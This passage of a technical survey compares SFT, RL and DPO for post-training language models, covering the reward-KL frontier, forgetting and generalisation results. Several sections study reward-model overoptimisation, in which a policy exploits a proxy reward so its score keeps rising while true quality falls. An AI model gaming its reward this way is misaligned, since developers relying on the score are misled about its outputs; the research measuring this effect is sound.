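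SFT can also train on the reference model's own outputs that pass a check. With enough samples, this training set follows the filtered model's distribution, and a model that matches that distribution minimizes the SFT loss. The target is therefore the right-hand end of the yes-or-no frontier.

Keeping some failures in the training set gives the other points on the curve. If the reference model succeeds half the time, keeping all of its successes and one in nine of its failures gives a training set with a 90% success rate and the same distribution as the optimal policy at β = 0.46. SFT on that set and RL at that β have the same target, but SFT minimises forward KL to it and RL minimises reverse KL. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly could reach it with either method.

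In practice, the training set is limited and unevenly spread across prompts. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares GRPO with SFT on verified samples, notes that the number of training examples for each prompt is proportional to the base model's pass rate. A prompt with a 90% pass rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with a 10% rate, and a prompt with no correct samples supplies none. SFT still trains toward the filtered model for each prompt, but it gives more weight to the easier prompts.

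For graded rewards, developers can run SFT on best-of-n samples, as RAFT does. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* shows that selection schemes of this kind target the optimal policy for a reshaped reward. For best-of-n, if no two texts have the same reward, a text's reshaped reward is the log of the fraction of the reference model's texts that have a lower reward.

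Repeating the process reduces the exponentially large number of samples needed. If a model learns to match best-of-4 perfectly, taking the best of four of its own texts is the same as best-of-16 from the original model. Each further round multiplies the effective n by four but needs only four samples per example. In practice, SFT doesn't match its target perfectly, so errors can build up over the rounds.

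### SFT on outside text

SFT on text from people or another model usually has a target below the frontier. If the model matches its training data exactly, the identity above implies that its KL from the reference model is the smallest KL that achieves the same reward, plus the KL between the data and the optimal policy. The second term reflects everything besides reward that distinguishes the training texts, such as their length, vocabulary and topics.

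Suppose half of a reference model's reviews are favourable and, independently, half are in the first person. In the SFT data, 90% are favourable and 80% are in the first person. The shift towards favourable reviews adds 0.37 nats of distance from the reference model, and the shift towards the first person adds 0.19, for a total of 0.56. At that distance, as many as 97% of reviews could be favourable. Twenty independent features like the shift towards the first person would add 3.9 nats without making any more of the reviews favourable.

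Outside text may also omit kinds of writing that the reference model does equally well, and training on it then increases the KL divergence from the reference model without raising the reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses forgetting in a mathematical model with an old and a new kind of output. When the data contains only the new kind, the SFT loss is lowest when the trained model gives the old kind zero probability, even if it already produces both kinds correctly. RL keeps the old kind in this analysis because its target is defined to include the old kind. SFT also keeps the old kind if developers mix old examples into the data. The difference between the methods therefore comes from the target as well as the direction of the KL divergence.

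An SFT model can fall below the frontier without producing worse text, because the vertical axis shows only one reward and some of the extra KL may come from improvements that this reward doesn't measure. For example, SFT on careful summaries might also improve grammar, but a plot of factual accuracy against KL would show that improvement only as added distance.

### Errors, model limits and variety

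A policy on the frontier can still produce bad text if the reward model is wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 texts from the reference model is nonsense that the reward model overrates, scoring it one point above all the others. Under the optimal policy, nonsense makes up 0.3% of texts at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. All three policies are on the frontier for the learned reward. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, as n increases, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction only once. In the harmful case, quality improves up to some n and then declines, while the measured reward keeps rising.

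The derivation also allows the policy to be any distribution, but a real policy must be one the network can represent. Dymetman gives the example of a three-token text that passes if its first and last tokens match. If the model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, no setting of its parameters can produce the filtered model. Modern language models use all the earlier tokens, but Dymetman cites proofs that standard language models cannot match the filtered model for some simple checks. The highest reward a model with this limitation can reach at a given KL may be below the frontier, and at small β the best policy it can represent may be a collapsed one.

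Even a model on the frontier may have little variety. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among equally good texts, so if the reference model gives one of them 95% of their combined probability, the optimal policy does too. Below the frontier, reward and KL aren't enough to identify what caused the extra distance. One model may have dropped most of the good answers, while another has kept them all but changed their proportions or style. A separate measure of variety is needed to distinguish them.

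## How close do real methods come to that limit, and when does the score mislead?

The frontier is a mathematical limit, and a model's reward alone doesn't show how far below it the model is. Experimenters therefore run each method at several settings and plot reward against KL. A higher curve means more reward for the same distance from the reference model. The plot measures how well a method optimises if the score is exact, but when the score comes from a learned reward model, it can keep rising while the policy's texts get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

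### How DPO learns from comparisons

The best-known plot of this kind comes from the paper that introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that aims at the same optimal policy as penalised RL but doesn't sample texts during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / ρ(y)] + β · log Z

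Nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. The policy's own log-ratios can therefore stand in for a reward model's scores. For a pair in which a judge preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

DPO loss = log(1 + e^−m), where m = β · log[π(y⁺) / ρ(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻) / ρ(y⁻)]

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and the predicted chance of the judge's choice is 50%. Suppose judges would pick the first text 88% of the time, which corresponds to m = 2. At β = 1, the policy reaches m = 2 by multiplying the odds of the first text over the second by 7.4. At β = 0.1, it has to multiply them by about 485 million, which moves it much further from the reference model.

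Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight is 1/(1 + e^m), which starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.12 once m reaches 2, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. DPO learns from a fixed set of texts, as SFT usually does, but it also uses the rejected ones.

### Film reviews in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on continuing film reviews favourably. They first ran SFT on GPT-2 large with ordinary reviews and used the result as the reference model. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive text in each pair of continuations as the preferred one, and it also supplied the true reward for the evaluation. The experimenters made 22 training runs:

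| Method | What it learned from | What varied between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labelled pairs | β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 |
| PPO | A reward model trained on the pairs, or the true reward | KL target of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats |
| SFT on preferred texts | The better text of each pair | Random seed |
| Unlikelihood training | Both texts, raising one and lowering the other | Weight on the worse text, from 0.05 to 1 |

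After every 100 training steps, the experimenters measured the average true reward and the whole-text KL on test prompts. DPO had the highest reward at every KL. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the true reward, both in an off-the-shelf version and in one they had tuned further.

PPO with a learned reward used the same comparisons and penalised objective as DPO, so its lower curve suggests poor optimisation rather than a limit set by the objective. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients are the cause, because PPO has to estimate a baseline that DPO doesn't need.

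The objectives match less closely when PPO uses the true reward. The labels always favoured the more positive text, however small its lead, and under the Bradley–Terry model a preference that is certain implies an infinite gap in reward. DPO therefore learned the classifier's ranking of texts, while PPO with the true reward also had the size of each gap.

SFT on preferred texts was unlikely to move far from the reference model in this test. If both texts in a pair come from the reference model, the preferred one is a best-of-2 sample, and a model that matched such samples exactly would be at most 0.19 nats from the reference model. SFT also has no setting like β to increase that distance.

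This is a small setting with an exact reward, so DPO's curve couldn't show overoptimisation of a flawed score. The experimenters also didn't compute the ideal frontier, so the plot ranks the methods but doesn't show how far the best one fell below that frontier.

DPO's lead over PPO was narrower on summaries of Reddit posts. With both models at temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. In direct comparisons, human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries barely improved the SFT model.

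### The same test up to 2026

Later researchers reused the film-review test, mostly to show that another method beats DPO. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) confirmed that versions of DPO did better than two PPO implementations that had access to the true reward. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reported that a variant that controls KL token by token earned higher reward than DPO at low KL.

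*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why DPO can fall short. It proves that a general form of DPO, given many samples per prompt, minimises the forward KL from the optimal policy to the trained one, whereas penalised RL minimises the reverse KL. The difference matters when the network can't represent the optimal policy exactly.

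Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, samples several texts from the reference model and matches the policy's log-ratios to the rewards by minimising reverse KL. On film reviews, it achieved more reward than DPO or PPO at the same KL. DPO improved when it learned from four scored texts per prompt rather than a single labelled pair, but got worse with eight. Ji and colleagues see this as a sign of the forward-KL problem.

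They also tested the methods on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons each method won, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Method | Learned from | Against SFT | Against the dataset's preferred summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| EXO | Pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| DPO | Reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 |
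| EXO | Reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| Best of 128 | Reward model | 83.5 | 60.0 |

PPO beat both versions of DPO, the reverse of the 2023 result. The base model was different, and DPO had to use the same hyperparameters as EXO, which may have hurt its performance. Even so, DPO doesn't beat PPO in every setup.

RL can also reach the same reward with less KL. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) describes an RL algorithm that learns from the relative rewards of pairs of texts. On Reddit summaries, DPO had a 25% higher KL than this algorithm at the same reward. On a dialogue dataset, the new algorithm's curve of reward against KL was above those of both DPO and PPO. A learned model provided the rewards, and its scores agreed with GPT-4's judgments only after the experimenters adjusted them for KL.

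Two studies from 2026 show that other methods can improve on DPO's trade-off between reward and KL on film reviews. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left GPT-2 large's weights unchanged and added trained vectors to the output of four of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. This matched the reward of a released DPO model at a KL of about 0.0166 nats per token, compared with 0.0183 for DPO. The difference is small, and the comparison includes only one DPO model, which was trained on different data.

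In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) kept DPO and changed only which pairs to label. With 175 comparisons to label, they either picked the most informative prompts out of 1,000 or picked which two of eight continuations to compare for each prompt. Both methods raised DPO's curve above the one from arbitrary selection. Two papers can therefore report different curves for the same algorithm because they labeled different pairs.

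### A stand-in for human judges

Measuring overoptimisation requires a judgement of quality that is separate from the reward model, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point of a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts, marking the text with the higher gold reward as the better one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

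They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy. The model had already been through SFT on human demonstrations of following instructions. They used PPO, with no KL penalty by default, in one set of experiments and best-of-n in the other. As KL grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected with a small proxy.

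| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared by n = 10, and further selection replaced it with worse answers that the proxy scored higher. The clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The last row also shows a weakness of the design, since the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want.

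### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward with two formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

RL: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ by method and proxy. In both formulas, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly it turns down later. The researchers chose the formulas because they fit the data well. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The RL formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

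The formulas imply that best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL at which it peaks, and RL at about 7.4 times. The table illustrates this with invented constants that make both curves peak at a gold reward of 1 and a KL of 4. In the experiments, RL peaked at a much higher KL than best-of-n did.

| KL | d | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
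| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 5 | −1.25 | 0.21 |

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. For RL, a single value of a worked for every proxy size, and b fell smoothly as size increased. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make overoptimisation worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL as the smaller policy's.

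### Why quality rises and then falls

The pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the simplest version, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random error. Selecting for a high proxy reward then partly selects for lucky errors. If both quantities are normally distributed and independent, the expected gain in gold reward is a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward:

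share = variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error)

If the error has half the variance of the gold reward, two-thirds of each gain is real. This share never becomes negative, so random error of this kind slows progress but never reverses it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the extra words no longer help. The overrated nonsense texts in the earlier frontier example have a similar effect.

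Fresh comparisons should help with this, and the RL formula gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If distances in d add up and a and b stay the same, the total gold reward is k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), which equals the single-round value plus b · d · log k. With the constants from the table and d = 4, going from one round to two would raise the gold reward from 0.61 to 2.0. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

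### RL moved further than best-of-n for the same gain

RL's gold reward peaked and began to fall at a much higher KL than best-of-n's. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the log of n, while the KL of PPO without a KL penalty grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

Best-of-n is close to the frontier for the score it selects on, so these PPO runs were well below that frontier. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward. These runs had no KL penalty to discourage such changes, so they are weak evidence about how close a well-tuned run with a penalty could come to the frontier.

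It also means that KL can be used to compare how far policies have been optimised against a reward model only if they were produced by the same method. At 8 nats, a best-of-n policy may be well into overoptimisation while a PPO policy is still improving. Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing the two methods. Their gold rewards looked much more alike when plotted against it, though RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first and then reached a higher peak gold reward.

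### What the KL penalty changed

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty for a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory predicts, but made no measurable difference to the gold reward at that KL. The penalised policies stopped moving away from the base model sooner, so ending an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold reward.

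The penalised policies were closer to the frontier when measured by the proxy, but none of the extra reward reflected better texts. Ziegler and colleagues had given, as one reason for the penalty, that it keeps the policy where the reward is trustworthy. In this experiment it did so only by limiting the distance from the base model, and it didn't lead to better texts at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

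### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model, but its policies overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin m. They used seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

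The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With small β, the models usually performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once. IPO kept KL lower at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline.

Gao's formula for RL fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as Gao's RL formula, so the data don't favour either one. The training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. A DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs of texts by its implicit rewards had almost no relation to its win rate.

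The cause here is that DPO's loss depends only on the texts in its pairs and does not determine the probability of any other text. In RL, the cause is that the policy finds texts that the reward model overrates. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. Any policy that gives those two replies equal probability then minimizes DPO's loss, including one that nearly always writes the third reply, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

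DPO still performed better in the 2023 film-review plot, which showed true reward against KL. But the same classifier produced the labels and the scores, and only one quality mattered in the task. Human preferences between summaries are noisier and depend on many qualities at once, so a policy can more easily fit the comparisons and still write worse texts.

### How much KL the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Let K be the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and σ the standard deviation of the true reward. Let p be the fraction of all possible texts that would be relevant answers to a given prompt. The gain in true reward then satisfies

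gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof of the KL part is short. The earlier derivation of the optimal policy showed that the penalised objective can never exceed β · log Z. Set β = 1 and use t · (R − μ) as the reward, where R is the true reward, μ is its average under the reference model and t is any positive number. This gives

t · gain − K ≤ log E[exp(t · (R − μ))]

where the average is over the reference model's texts. If their true rewards are normally distributed, the right-hand side is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

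gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms on the right-hand side then equal σ · √(2K)/2, so their sum is σ · √(2K). This is the same square-root frontier as before, and it holds regardless of how the policy was produced.

The data part of the bound comes from counting texts. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about other texts. The policy can do no better than pick the top relevant text. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ · √(2 · log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

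If p were 1%, 600 comparisons would cap the gain at 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 would cap it at 4.2, so 500 times the data would less than double the limit. The useful KL budget grows just as slowly, by only about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparison sets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, so its general shape can't be improved. Past the point where data become the limit, the bound implies that more KL can't raise the best achievable gain, but it doesn't imply that the gain will decline.

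The formula's derivation treats each text's reward as independent of the others, but a real reward model generalises from one text to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula in an updated version of Gao's experiment. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The training data were up to 300,000 comparisons between answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had written to 1,000 prompts.

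For each proxy, the researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They repeated this with an approximation of the optimal policy, reweighting the same answers by the exponential of their proxy reward. They then fitted a straight line relating peak gold reward to each of several functions of M. The table shows the share of variation each function explained (R²) for best-of-n with the smallest proxy.

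| Function of M | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are less decisive between √(log M) and log M, because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and is almost a straight line in log M over that range. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin, with an R² of 0.989 and about 0.97. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The R² range of 97% to 99% in the abstract covers only the noise-free runs.

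The experiment increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from a greater variety of prompts. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed for the four prompts examined, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend closely on normality. The researchers didn't train any policies; both optimisation methods selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, which kept the results at or near the proxy's frontier. PPO needed much more KL for the same gain in Gao's experiments, so it could need considerably more KL than the formula suggests to get the same benefit from its comparisons.

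## Which method moves the model further from where it started?

RL usually moves a model less than SFT does when both reach the same accuracy on a new task, and the RL model keeps more of its earlier abilities. Much of this difference comes from the texts the two methods train on, and changing the SFT data can eliminate or even reverse it. However, PPO, an RL method, needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

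### The same accuracy with less forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. The RL runs used GRPO with a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, paired with answers from outside the model being trained. The mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o.

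They measured forgetting by the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). Settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model learns and forgets, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. With SFT, the old scores fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

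Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One of their tests, AlpacaEval, covers open-ended writing. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles it won none, and after RL on the same puzzles it won 42.0%. When trained on instruction following instead, it won 23.5% after SFT and 43.1% after RL. Their RL runs had a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

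### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They used a toy task that needed little enough compute for hundreds of runs. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network first learned this task together with recognising items of clothing. It then trained on the digits alone, and they measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on clothing.

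When the experimenters plotted forgetting against the forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), on the digit task, the SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96), compared with an R² of 0.71 in the language models. The forward KL averages over the original model's outputs, whereas RL's usual penalty is the reverse KL. The reverse KL did nearly as well on the digit task, with an R² of 0.93. No measure of change in the network's weights had an R² above 0.58.

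Chen and colleagues measured the same forward KL in their own experiments and found a correlation with forgetting of only 0.52 (R² = 0.27). The table gives the KL in nats, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training, and "outside answers" means SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

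| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, outside answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
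| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

RL has the lowest KL and the smallest drop on other tasks in every row. Across rows, KL predicts forgetting poorly. The Llama model moved 70.6 nats on arithmetic with no drop on other tasks, while the Qwen model lost 14 points on them after moving only 3 nats. In four of the six rows, the SFT model with the higher KL forgot less than the other.

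*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results. On one dataset, models with higher KL forgot more, but on another they often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each correlation is based on only six models.

One likely reason is that these studies measure KL on the new task's prompts, while forgetting happens on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses the old task's prompts instead:

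change in average reward on the old task ≤ (range of the reward) × √(KL / 2)

Here KL is the whole-text divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over texts that the old policy writes for the old task. With a yes-or-no reward, a KL of 0.02 nats limits the drop on the old task to at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, the largest drop possible. KL measured on the new prompts can substitute for KL on the old task only if the two tasks are similar.

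Luo and colleagues also found that RL does not always preserve old abilities. They trained models that read images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and both SFT and RL caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning on the new tasks without reducing the forgetting of earlier ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that RL looked safer in earlier studies because those studies used datasets that were older than the model and may have been in its pretraining data.

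### Why RL tends to stay closer

RL reinforces texts that the policy already produces, whereas SFT trains the policy to imitate whatever texts the developers supply. In the earlier five-output example, the filtered model is 0.69 nats from the base model. If a teacher always gives the first output, which passes, a model that imitates it perfectly also succeeds 100% of the time but is 2.30 nats away. SFT does not favour the closer solution, because its loss depends only on the teacher's texts.

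Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for yes-or-no rewards. They describe RL as a repeated cycle in which the policy writes texts, the failures are discarded, and the policy moves towards the distribution of the rest. Under their assumptions, even without a KL penalty, this cycle converges to the policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model among those that always pass. The proof requires the possible policies to form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't. It therefore explains why RL tends to stay close to the starting model, but doesn't guarantee that a real run will find the closest solution.

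To find out whether RL's advantage comes from using the policy's own texts or from learning from bad ones, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the chemistry model in four ways:

| Source of the texts | Learns from right answers only | Learns from right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled from the current policy. SimPO, like DPO, learns from pairs of right and wrong answers, but it doesn't use a reference model. The two methods that trained on the policy's own texts behaved similarly, and both reached the same accuracy as the other two with much less KL and forgetting. Training on wrong answers as well made little difference in either group.

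Chen and colleagues' results with REINFORCE mostly agree. Models trained with it on general knowledge and arithmetic forgot as little as those trained with GRPO, but they also learned less in most cases, which makes low forgetting easier to achieve. When trained on instruction following, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, even though it improved slightly more at instruction following with GRPO.

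Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a rival view in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in turn. Its score on MMMU, a test of general knowledge with images, fell from 52.1% to 40.1% under SFT and rose to 54.2% under RL. The SFT learning rate was ten times the RL rate, which may explain some of the gap. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the paper as attributing RL's advantage to negative examples. In the 2026 revision, however, Lai, Zhao and colleagues argue that RL forgets less because it concentrates its updates on prompts the model can already partly solve and learns little from those beyond its ability.

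The four-way test is evidence against negative examples as the cause, but it doesn't rule out this newer explanation. If every answer the policy generates for a prompt is wrong, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE learn nothing from that prompt, while SFT and SimPO still train on the outside answer. The two on-policy methods therefore differed from the other two both in training on the policy's own texts and in skipping the hardest prompts.

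### Is the algorithm or the data responsible?

If distance from the original model causes forgetting, SFT should forget less when its training texts keep the model close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the digit task, where they could calculate which always-correct distribution of labels was closest to the original model. This distribution is the filtered model, which keeps only the digits of the right parity, in the proportions that the network already gave them. SFT on labels drawn from it forgot less than RL at the same accuracy. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

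Chen and colleagues came close to the second result. Their SFT models trained on texts from an RL run gained slightly less than the RL models and forgot slightly more. But their results appear to contradict the first result, because SFT on the model's own correct answers also trains toward the filtered model, and it caused severe forgetting in their table.

The size of the output space may explain this. The digit network has ten possible outputs, so a set of labelled images represents the ideal distribution well. Chen and colleagues had at most five answers per prompt, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A model trained heavily on those answers learns their exact wording and moves away from the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in their experiments, but the model then fell short of the target accuracy.

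Chen and colleagues had the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. SFT on these answers matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on answers from outside the model, and it caused little or no forgetting. This training was still supervised, so low forgetting doesn't require an RL algorithm.

When the answers come from another model, the match between the two models matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a Qwen model from the same family as Qwen3-32B. The Qwen model even scored higher than the RL models on a set of difficult science questions outside its training domain.

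### Does RL generalise while SFT memorises?

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before training. Researchers also dispute how well newly learned skills carry over to unfamiliar problems, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) warns that comparisons of SFT and RL often confuse this question with forgetting. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their SFT models steadily lost accuracy on altered versions of a card game and a navigation task.

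Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and traced much of it to the prompts. In one task, Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a test prompt replaced these words with numbers, the SFT model's success rate fell from 98% to 0%. When the researchers kept the numbers in the prompt but had the game accept only the original words, the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzle, but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied in training.

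One change to the SFT data used random words for the moves, and another added written reasoning to the answers. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Original puzzle | Numbers for moves | Random symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT, varied words | 91 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
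| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT, varied words and reasoning | 100 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves, adding reasoning helped with two boxes, and combining the two beat RL in every column. The combination also beat RL on nearly all versions of an arithmetic card game. Lin and colleagues also tried penalising the SFT model's distance from the base model. This improved on answer-only SFT but did worse than varied prompts on renamed moves, so staying close to the base model was not enough for good generalisation.

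The RL models are a weak baseline in places. The Llama version solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles. The written reasoning also came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with RL on the same tasks. SFT could pass on what that model had learned, but the experiment doesn't show that SFT could have learned it without RL.

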